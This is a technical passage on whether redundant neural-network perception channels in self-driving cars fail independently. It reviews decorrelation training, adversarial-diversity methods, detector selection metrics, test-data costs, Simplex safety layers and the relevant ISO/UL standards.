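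A learned detector will sometimes exceed the bound, and Watson and colleagues point out that contracts then give no measure of safety. If each frame exceeds the bound with probability p, the probability that at least one of 55 frames does so is at most 55p, however the frames depend on each other. Keeping 55p below 10⁻⁵ requires p to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but Salay and colleagues' detector missed the car ahead in about one frame in 20.

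As a compromise, Peper and colleagues replace each error rate in the table with a confidence interval and calculate the system's safety for the worst rates within the intervals. This guards against moderate errors in the table. But a miss rate interval of, say, 9% to 11% does not cover an object that the detector misses every time.

Peper and colleagues' method also checks whether the intervals still fit data from a new environment. It calculates a confidence for each state of the system, such as a particular position and speed. The lowest value is the cautious choice for the whole system, but it can be very low just because one state has little data. They therefore prefer the median in practice, but the median can stay high even if the error rates are wrong in the few states that lead to a crash.

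## Methods for making redundant networks fail differently

Engineers can also try to reduce the dependence by building or training redundant networks to fail on different inputs. They usually do this by giving the networks different training data, architectures or sensors, but these differences do not guarantee the different failures that a safety argument needs. When two networks learn from separate data, nothing in their training rewards one for being right where the other is wrong. In the earlier tests on letters and photographs, disjoint training data made errors less correlated, but the networks failed together at least as often because each had become less accurate.

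Several methods therefore build the difference into training itself. They need a yardstick, because a lower correlation is not always an improvement.

### What a lower correlation is worth

Suppose two networks each miss 1% of hazards, including 0.5% that both miss. The table shows three ways training could change these rates.

| Pair of networks | Each misses | Both miss | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
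| Original pair | 1% | 0.5% | 0.49 |
| Each gains new misses of its own | 2% | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| Each becomes much weaker | 3% | 0.7% | 0.21 |
| Each learns a different part of what both missed | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

The correlation falls by more than half in every case, but only the last pair is safer than the original. When failures are rare and the correlation ρ is much larger than each network's failure rate p, the joint failure rate is roughly ρp, so it falls only if ρ shrinks by a larger factor than p grows.

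One weak network is enough to lower the correlation. If the networks fail with probabilities p₁ < p₂, the correlation cannot exceed

√[p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁))].

If the better network misses 1% of hazards (p₁) and the weaker one misses 10% (p₂), the correlation between their misses can be at most 0.30. It reaches that limit when the weaker network misses every hazard that the better one misses, and therefore adds nothing. An engineer who saw only the correlation might still prefer this pair to two good networks with a correlation of 0.49.

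### Training networks to disagree

Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in 1999, trains a group of networks to be accurate on average but different from one another. In the general form given by Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, training minimises

L = L(average output) − γD.

The first term is the error of the group's average output. D measures how far the individual outputs lie from that average, and γ sets how strongly training rewards disagreement. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) describes γ as managing a trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

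The method suits numerical estimates, whose errors can cancel. If a car is 50 metres away and two networks estimate 46 and 54 metres, the average is exactly right. But if the requirement allows an error of only one metre, both networks have failed on the same input, so their disagreement has improved the average without making their failures independent.

Classification offers less room for such cancelling. If two networks are both 99% sure of the right class, they can disagree more only if at least one becomes less sure. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested four ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement on nearly 600 groups of image classifiers. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 groups of small networks, but it made 61% of 134 groups of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. In a group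 of three larger networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward and to 70.2% with a strong one.

Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary group of networks would already have correctly classified most of the images on which the reward increased disagreement most. On such images, disagreement can create new failures in one network, as in the second row of the table above, without removing any that the networks share.

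Abe and colleagues also assembled more than 1,000 groups from existing networks. When the individual networks were equally good, groups with mixed architectures did slightly better than groups of copies. But the best groups consisted of the most accurate networks, which disagreed least. Less disagreement does not by itself mean more correlated errors. Abe and colleagues scored each group's averaged prediction, so their results do not show how often all the networks in a group fail together.

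Other research on negative correlation learning also suggests that network size matters. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (2020) found that the value of diversity depends on the capacity of the individual networks and that diversity can be very beneficial for small ones. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) reports more favorable results, with gains on several benchmarks even when the classifiers share a backbone. But a shared backbone is still a common cause of failure, which matters for a safety argument even if average accuracy improves.

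More recently, Yunis extended the question to language models. He trained groups of six small models on simple stories and tested them on articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Three versions of negative correlation learning gave prediction errors of 7.66 to 7.69, compared with 7.68 for models that differed only in their random starting weights. The differences were within the variation between runs.

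Yunis also penalised similarity between the models' internal features. This worked well with image networks, where a simple classifier using the features of the whole group reached 35.7% accuracy on a new task, up from 29.8%. It brought no gain with language models. Their internal features became less alike, but the models still responded to the task in much the same way, which suggests that networks can be made to differ internally and still make similar errors.

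### Penalising shared mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues tried to discourage shared errors directly during training. Whenever one network gives a wrong answer, their method penalises the other for the probability q it assigns to that answer. The penalty is −log(1 − q), so it is about 2.3 if the other network is 90% sure of the mistake and only about 0.1 if it is 10% sure. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary training loss.

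For two networks that read handwritten letters, a mild penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced the correlation between their errors from about 0.7 to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. An extreme penalty (λ = 200) lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the individual networks dropped from 91% to about 72%. Two networks that were each 72% accurate would fail together on 7.8% of letters even if their errors were uncorrelated, compared with about 6.5% for the pair trained without the penalty.

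Gottschalk and colleagues then trained groups of five networks in the same way.

| Weight of the penalty | Mean correlation | Accuracy of each network | At least one of five right | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |

The benefit depends on the fusion rule. If one correct network is enough, a moderate penalty reduces failures slightly. Under a majority vote, the same penalty already does harm, because at least three networks must be correct. Even in the best case, all five networks are wrong on about 3% of letters, whereas five independent networks with an error rate of 9% would all be wrong on about six letters in a million.

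With the strongest penalty, one network kept 91% accuracy while another fell to 39%. The formula for the maximum correlation limits the correlation between two such networks' errors to 0.25, even if the weaker one fails wherever the better one does. The low accuracy of the weak networks may therefore explain part of the drop in mean correlation.

In single runs, the share of letters that at least one network read correctly was highest at a mean correlation of about 0.4. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the networks to zero correlation, but doing so lowered that share. A different penalty, applied to the correlation itself, produced negative correlations but improved the group less than the first method did.

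The penalty also had little effect on errors that both networks make confidently. For two networks trained with λ = 7.5, the correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.07 on the eighth of letters they were least certain about, but stayed at 0.96 or higher on the half they were most confident about.

### Different views of the same object

Changing the input reduced the correlation far more than the penalty did. Gottschalk and colleagues took three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, rotated them by five fixed angles and flattened each view into an image. They trained each of five networks to recognize the digits from one angle. The mean correlation between the networks' errors was only 0.24 without any special training, perhaps because a 3 that looks like an 8 from one angle may be unmistakable from another.

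The digit networks were much weaker than the letter networks, with accuracies of 70% to 82%, so the two correlations are not directly comparable. The gain from redundancy is easier to compare. On average, a single digit network was wrong on about 25% of the test images, while all five were wrong on about 3%, roughly an eightfold reduction. With ordinary training, the letter networks showed only about a twofold reduction, from 9% to 4%.

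The digit networks still did not fail independently. If they had, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of images, not 3%. Adding the penalty on shared mistakes lowered the correlation further, to 0.15 at the highest weight, but again by making the networks less accurate. At least one of the five was right on 88% of images instead of 97%, and a majority were right on 22% instead of 82%.

Five views of one digit are a very simple stand-in for a camera, a lidar and a radar, and Gottschalk and colleagues leave open whether decorrelation training could help with real sensors. They estimate that the lowest correlation in their experiments would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten, even if the individual networks lost no accuracy.

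### Giving networks different weaknesses to attack

Other methods defend against adversarial examples, which often transfer from one network to another. An attack is less likely to defeat all the networks if it has to exploit a different weakness in each.

Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), from 2019, makes networks differ in the probabilities they assign to classes other than their top choice. Two networks can both assign 90% to "lorry", while one gives the remaining 10% mainly to "bus" and the other mainly to "bridge". An attack that makes the first network classify the lorry as a bus may then not have the same effect on the second. The method has nothing to vary in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an obstacle is present, because only one other answer can receive the remaining probability.

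Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use the loss gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases a network's error fastest. If the gradients g₁ and g₂ of two networks point the same way, one change harms both. The method measures their alignment by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) ÷ (|g₁| |g₂|),

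which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) combines the cosines of all pairs in the group:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs a, b.

Training minimises the networks' average error plus a multiple of this term. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested groups of five networks on small photographs, using attacks developed on a separate group. Under the most successful attack with small changes to the image, accuracy was 50% for a group trained this way and 9% for an ordinary group. With changes three times as large, accuracy fell to 12% and 3%. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.1% to 16.0%.

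Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, instead try to make each network vulnerable through different features. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take two training images, for example a cat and a lorry.
2. Change the cat picture slightly, until one network's internal features for it resemble those for the lorry. A person still sees a cat.
3. Train the other networks to classify the altered picture as a cat.
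4. Repeat this with each network in turn as the one to deceive.

In symbols, network i learns by minimising

Σ L_i(x′_j, y), summed over all other networks j,

where x′_j is the picture altered to deceive network j, y is its true label and L_i is the error of network i. The loss is small only if network i does not depend on the features that misled the others.

Among groups of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that defeated one DVERGE network also defeated another. The share was 60% to 70% for ADP networks and more than 80% between two of the three GAL networks. Training networks to differ in a plausible way therefore does not ensure that they fail on different attacks, even when the attacks are the kind the method is meant to stop. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE alone remains weak against attackers who know all the networks.

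*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods when combined with adversarial training, in which networks learn from attacked images. It also proposes a method, CEAT, which gives more weight to training images on which the other networks in the group disagree. The table shows the results for small photographs in ten classes, with accuracy under a combination of several strong attacks in the last column.

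| Method | What it changes | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of the other classes | 84.2% | 36.1% |
| GAL | Direction of the loss gradients | 79.6% | 34.7% |
| DVERGE | Features that attacks exploit | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| CEAT, set for robustness | Weight of disputed images | 85.7% | 51.8% |

CEAT performs best, and it works by training each network harder on the images where the others disagree, rather than by directly pushing the networks to differ. The attacks still fool the ensemble on almost half of the images.

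These results do not give a joint failure rate for ordinary driving. A loss gradient describes how tiny changes to an image affect a network's loss, whereas fog or darkness changes the whole scene. Two networks with opposite gradients at noon could still both miss a pedestrian at night. Engineers who want to use such training for redundancy also have to measure how often the networks miss the same objects in natural images.

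### Measuring diversity to choose detectors

Instead of training networks to differ, engineers can test existing ones and pick a combination whose errors overlap little. For object detection, Nagao and Machida proposed two measures in October 2026 that require no choice of fusion rule. For each image, they collect all real objects and all falsely reported ones. They then calculate two shares and average them over the images:

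- Coverage of errors is 1 minus the share of objects on which every detector is wrong.
- Certainty of accurate prediction is 1 minus the share on which at least one detector is wrong.

Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage is then 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. According to Nagao and Machida, the reliability of the combined system lies between these two values under any voting rule.

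Coverage is an upper limit that is often unattainable. It counts every miss or false alarm made by only one of the two detectors as corrected, but no simple vote between them can correct both kinds of error.

Nagao and Machida's case study in CARLA illustrates this gap. They started with YOLOv8n and added detectors of other designs one at a time. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

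| Number of detectors | All wrong | At least one wrong | Average precision, "either" rule | Average precision, all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 27.5% | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 30.0% | 0.584 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 37.2% | 0.563 | 0.410 |

Going from two detectors to five cut the shared errors by more than half but made the "either" rule's output slightly worse, probably because each new detector added its own false alarms. RetinaNet, the best single detector, had an average precision of 0.588. The best of the 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors reached only 0.591.

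Nagao and Machida also ran YOLOv8n on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. All five results were wrong for 9.7% of objects, about half the rate for one camera but twice the rate for five different detectors. Average precision fell under every voting rule. One reason is that the test compared every result with the central view, but objects appear in a different place, or behind something else, when the camera is off-centre.

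Nagao and Machida recommend extending a pair by adding a detector that has low certainty with both existing ones. Starting from FCOS and SSD, this rule selects RT-DETR, which raises coverage from 92.9% to 94.7%, more than any other candidate. The rule ranks the other candidates less reliably. YOLOv5n has the second-lowest average certainty but comes fourth of five in coverage. Low certainty can also mean that a detector makes many errors, so the rule can favour a weak one. When the pool is small enough, measuring the shared errors of each complete combination is safer.

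For a safety argument, engineers would need to count misses separately from false alarms and give more weight to objects in the car's path. They would also need to choose the combination of networks using one set of recordings and measure its performance on another. The combination that scores best on the first set usually does so partly by chance, so its score there overstates its performance.

### Several encoders in one network

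*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (January 2026) places the diversity inside a single network. In its general design, each sensor has its own encoder, and all encoders produce features in a common format. A transformer merges these features, and further layers turn them into object positions or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder is supposed to supply enough information for the car to keep driving with reduced performance.

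The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It leaves to future work how to verify that the encoders' features are independent and that the network keeps working when a sensor fails.

The implementation it outlines is also less separate than the general design. Software projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps to create a depth image and aligns this with the camera's view. A single transformer then encodes both images. The other encoder reads text, such as a driver's request to change the route. Camera and lidar therefore share the alignment step, the encoder and everything after it, so a fault in any of these can affect both.

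Even with truly separate encoders, the network would have only one output, so engineers could not multiply the failure rates of its branches. They could still test how much protection the branches provide by replaying the same recordings with the camera alone, the lidar alone and both together. If the network detects a pedestrian from lidar alone but misses the same pedestrian when it also receives a dark camera image, the fusion lost information that the lidar had provided.

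## What can be claimed without assuming independence

Engineers can reduce the dependence between channels through their choice of sensors, training data and networks, but this does not establish how much dependence remains. A safety case needs either evidence that the remaining dependence is small enough or an argument that holds despite it.

### Test data with and without independence

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much labelled data it would take to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's. Their most favourable case starts from German traffic in 2019, with about 250 million kilometres driven per death. They require a car ten times as safe and allow perception errors half of the remaining risk. The tolerable probability of a fatal accident is then

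p_tol = (1 ÷ 250 million) × 1/10 × 1/2 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre.

Showing this directly at 95% confidence takes 3 ÷ p_tol, or 15 billion kilometres, without a fatal failure. At one labelled image every 10 metres, that is 1.5 × 10¹² images. The table compares this with testing two redundant channels separately. The costs are based on the paper's lowest estimate, about €0.78 per image.

| What engineers test | Distance | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
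|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system | 15 billion km | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two channels, if independent | 520,000 km | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels, if ρ = 0.01 | 370 million km | 36.9 billion | €29 billion |

The result depends on the choice of unit, as it does with failures per hour. The figure of 52 million comes from multiplying failure probabilities per kilometre, but multiplying them per image would give about 5 million.

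The problem is less severe when the target is less strict. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that a German research project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for a train's perception system. About 300 representative encounters without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, with no assumption about how the channels fail together.

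### The cost of showing that the correlation is low

The correlation between channel failures is negligible only if it is no larger than about the failure probability of each channel, which here is √p_tol, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who wanted to measure the correlation once and then test the channels separately would therefore need a measurement precise enough to detect correlations that small.

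Suppose the true correlation is zero. The correlation r that engineers measure in N observations will still differ from zero by chance. Gottschalk and colleagues use Fisher's transformation,

½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)],

which is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1 ÷ √(N − 3). For small r it almost equals r itself, so the measured correlation has a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √N. To rule out correlations above √p_tol, engineers need

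z ÷ √N ≤ √p_tol, which gives N ≥ z² ÷ p_tol,

where z depends on the confidence level. Direct testing takes 3 ÷ p_tol, so measuring the correlation saves nothing.

Gottschalk and colleagues give z² as 2.706 for a 5% error probability, which is the value for a one-sided test. Their formula is for a two-sided interval, where z² is 3.84. A one-sided test would be defensible, since a negative correlation does no harm. The required distance is 14 billion kilometres if z² is 2.706 and 19 billion if it is 3.84.

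The two tests require about the same driving distance because both depend on joint failures of the channels, which are rare and are failures of the whole system. If the channels are independent and each fails with probability √p_tol per kilometre, engineers can expect N × p_tol joint failures in N kilometres, or about four when N = 3.84 ÷ p_tol. To distinguish independence from a small dependence, they have to drive far enough to see a few of these failures. With so few events, the normal approximation is crude, so the constants are only rough.

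One way of multiplying needs no independence:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first misses).

An engineer could therefore test the second channel only on hazards that the first one missed. Suppose the first misses one hazard in 1,000 and the target for the pair is 5 × 10⁻⁷, as in the stopped-vehicle example. The second may then miss at most one in 2,000 of the hazards that the first missed. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 of those hazards, and the first channel needs about 6 million encounters to miss that many, which is the same number needed to test the pair directly.

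The method saves effort only if engineers can find the first channel's misses with less work than test driving takes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar approach to needless emergency braking. Engineers multiply the rate of false collision predictions by the probability that the braking software acts on one, and may estimate that probability from recordings made with earlier cars. If they do, they must show that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as new ones, and how to show this remains an open problem. The paper reviews ten ways to reduce test driving and finds none that could fully replace it.

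### Modelling the shared causes

If engineers know what makes the channels fail together, they can put it into the calculation. Werling and colleagues do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it, its parents. The joint distribution is then

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × f(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

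Engineers can estimate each factor from a separate, smaller dataset.

In their example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the car brakes when two of its three sensor channels detect it too close ahead. The other vehicle's angle and sideways position and the car's own speed all influence the distance at which each channel detects it. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Draw a scene, with values for the angle, position and speed.
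2. Draw a detection distance for each channel, given that scene.
3. Take the middle of the three distances at which the channels request braking, since that is when the second channel agrees.
4. Calculate the collision speed, if any, and the risk of injury.

After 100,000 repetitions, the estimated rate of severe or fatal injuries was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Human drivers in the example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour across all situations, so this one scenario exceeded the whole budget about sevenfold. The main reason was the car's own speed. At higher speeds, all three channels detected the vehicle later and the car needed more distance to stop. Werling and colleagues therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative, but the method was useful because it identified a shared cause that the designers could control.

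The calculation still relies on independence in two places. The first is the variation that the model does not explain. For one sensor, the modelled factors explained only about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the simulation adds the rest as independent noise. If some of that noise has a common source, such as the other vehicle's paint, the channels will be late together more often than the model predicts. Suppose a detection is too late when the noise falls three standard deviations below its average. If the noise in two channels has a correlation of 0.5, both will be too late more than 40 times as often as they would if the noise were independent. Werling and colleagues describe how to include such a correlation once engineers have noticed it.

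The second is complete failures, where a channel never reports the vehicle. These are too rare to model in detail. Engineers split the data by any common cause they can identify. Otherwise they treat the failures as independent and support that assumption with technical measures, such as different sensors and separate training data.

Even if the channels fail independently, the sample of 1,000 staged encounters is too small for the target, because the vote's estimated failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the permissible 5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper's worked example for this scenario prints the three channels' miss rates as 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, but the fractions beside them are ten times as large. A reader who used the printed rates would wrongly conclude that the vote meets the target.

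### Targets for each channel

An annex to ISO 21448 describes how developers can turn a target for the whole system into a separate target for each redundant channel. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the method applies when each channel can perform the task alone and the system stays safe as long as one of them works. Developers must look for shared failure modes, then either verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in the statistical model.

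Betschinske and colleagues think the saving is easy to quantify, but warn that overlooked dependencies can invalidate it. They recommend that analysts have full access to the system's internal design, because a simplified model makes dependencies easier to miss. They also doubt that a fully independent second channel is usually economical for a whole function such as automatic emergency braking, so the method will mostly apply to parts of a function.

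For the statistical model, they point to two options that Berk and colleagues used for groups of sensors. The binomial model treats the errors as independent. The beta-binomial model draws a failure probability for each encounter from a beta distribution, and the sensors then fail independently with that probability. This is Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model with difficulty following a beta distribution.

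The choice of distribution matters when there are more than two channels. Suppose three channels each miss one hazard in 1,000, and each pair has a failure correlation of 0.1. In the beta-binomial model, all three miss the same hazard with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁹ in the binomial model. Other distributions with the same miss rates and correlations give anything from zero to 10⁻⁴.

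*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of dependence in another way. It divides the permissible risk among the perception system's limitations, such as missed objects and false detections. It multiplies each limitation's probability by the conditional probabilities that the limitation leads to a dangerous situation, that the car cannot control the situation and that harm follows. It then adds the results as if no two limitations ever occurred together.

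When any single limitation is enough to cause harm, adding the probabilities of the limitations gives an upper bound on the probability of harm, even if the limitations are dependent. Adding does not help with redundant channels, where harm requires several failures at once.

### A channel simple enough to verify

If one of two channels never fails, the pair never fails, however the other one behaves. Designers can therefore avoid the question of correlation by making one channel simple enough to prove correct. Sha introduced this idea for control systems as Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system leaves the region where the simple controller can guarantee safety.

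Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex*, a learned system drives the car while a safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional algorithm that groups nearby lidar points. Its developers proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the safety layer detects, the safety layer stops the car.

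The formula also limits the car's speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 10 centimetres. The safety layer is certain to detect a box 50 centimetres high from 40 metres away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can travel at about 64 km/h and still stop within that distance. For an obstacle 20 centimetres high, the guaranteed distance is only 10 metres and the safe speed about 28 km/h. Drivers are unlikely to accept that speed on a motorway, so the designers have to decide which obstacles the guarantee need not cover.

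Perception Simplex also brakes too often, because it treats every obstacle in view as being in the car's path. Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use the lane boundaries detected by the learned system. The safety layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Designers normally forbid a verified component to rely on a learned one, so Bansal and colleagues had to prove when this is acceptable.

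They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. Two functions are "independent" if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other. Their theorem states that if the safety layer uses only functions independent of the learned obstacle detector, then

P(unsafe output | obstacle detector faulty, lane detector correct) = 0.

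A fault can reach the safety layer only from the lane detector, which by assumption has none, so the safety layer works and catches the missed obstacle. The guarantee would fail if the safety layer used a function that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both.

In a driving simulator, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system overlook a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex always stopped in time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed one route in ten and Synergistic Simplex completed seven. All the runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

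### What the two layers still share

Two functions can satisfy the graph condition even if a third feeds both, so the condition is not the same as statistical independence. In the simulation, a single learned model produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. A poor image could make the model misplace the lane and miss the car ahead at once, and the safety layer might then ignore an obstacle that it had detected correctly. The theorem does not cover this failure because it applies only when the lanes are right.

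Bansal and colleagues compare Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex when the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both faulty. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an unsafe output with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle leads to one with probability 0.5 unless the safety layer catches it, and a lane fault misleads Synergistic Simplex's safety layer with probability 0.5. By their formulas, the output is unsafe with probability 0.6 without a safety layer, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex. They accept the higher risk of Synergistic Simplex because a car with wrong lane data is in danger anyway, much like a car with defective brakes. The comparison is reasonable, but a single image can cause both the lane fault and the missed obstacle, while brake failures and missed obstacles do not usually share a cause in this way.

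The proof also assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. Both layers use the lidar, so heavy snow can affect both. The fallback channel in *Connected Dependability Cage* has the same weakness, because it fits simple shapes to clusters of lidar points, such as a rectangle for a vehicle, and the learned models may also use lidar. It also takes over only when a monitor detects something unfamiliar in the scene, so it does not protect against an error on an ordinary-looking vehicle.

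### A channel that may be perfect

Few engineers would claim to be certain that a channel is free of faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows what engineers can claim if they are only fairly confident. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B is simple and has probability p_B of being imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could make it fail in use. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, so the system fails only if both fail.

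A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires an imperfect B. The worst case is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B is imperfect with probability 1%, the system fails at most once in 100,000.

Multiplying p_A by p_B is valid because p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. Two failure rates can rise together on a difficult input, but whether B is perfect is fixed once it is built and does not depend on the input. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. The bound already covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

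Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and this uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. For example, the same team may have written the requirements for both channels. If it did poor work, A is probably less reliable and B is more likely to be imperfect. The table shows what an assessor might believe.

| Quality of the requirements | Assessor's probability | p_A | p_B | p_A × p_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
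| Good | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| Poor | 10% | 10⁻² | 50% | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Average | – | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.9% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the products is 5 × 10⁻⁴, almost eight times as high. The difference is the covariance between the assessor's beliefs about the two numbers. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C that some shared error makes both channels useless, and treating the remaining beliefs as independent. The system's failure probability is then at most

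C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

with p_A and p_B now standing for the average beliefs when there is no such error. If C is 10⁻⁵, no improvement in either channel can bring the claim below 10⁻⁵.

A learned detector is a poor candidate for channel B. Its developers expect it to miss some objects, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A. A geometric lidar detector is more plausible, but only within the conditions its proof covers. When fog or a low obstacle takes the car outside them, B gives no guarantee, and the bound becomes

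p_A × p_B + P(A fails and conditions are outside the proof).

Suppose 1% of encounters fall outside the conditions B can handle, and A misses 5% of hazards there. The second term is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times the 10⁻⁵ from the first example. Reducing it requires either a narrower operational design domain or a channel A that performs better in those conditions.

### What the standards require of learned channels

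ISO 21448 addresses dependence mainly through the independence analysis that developers need before setting reduced targets. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. Thomas and Conrad describe its advice on system architecture as generic, so developers still have to consider how their own design's components can fail. According to Werling and colleagues, the specification also presupposes that someone has already converted the vehicle's risk target into error rates for the learned components. Dependence between redundant channels matters in that conversion.

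In Werling and colleagues' example, the developers follow ISO/PAS 8800 by training the camera, lidar and radar channels on independent datasets and analysing the training tools for errors. These precautions are sensible but do not measure how independent the channels' failures are. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments with handwritten letters, networks trained on separate images still had a failure correlation of 0.58.

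UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for evaluating autonomous products, requires developers to present a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including redundancy and common-cause failures. It does not prescribe an architecture or set a limit on failure correlation. Developers who multiply the failure rates of two learned channels therefore have to justify the multiplication themselves, and an independent assessor has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.
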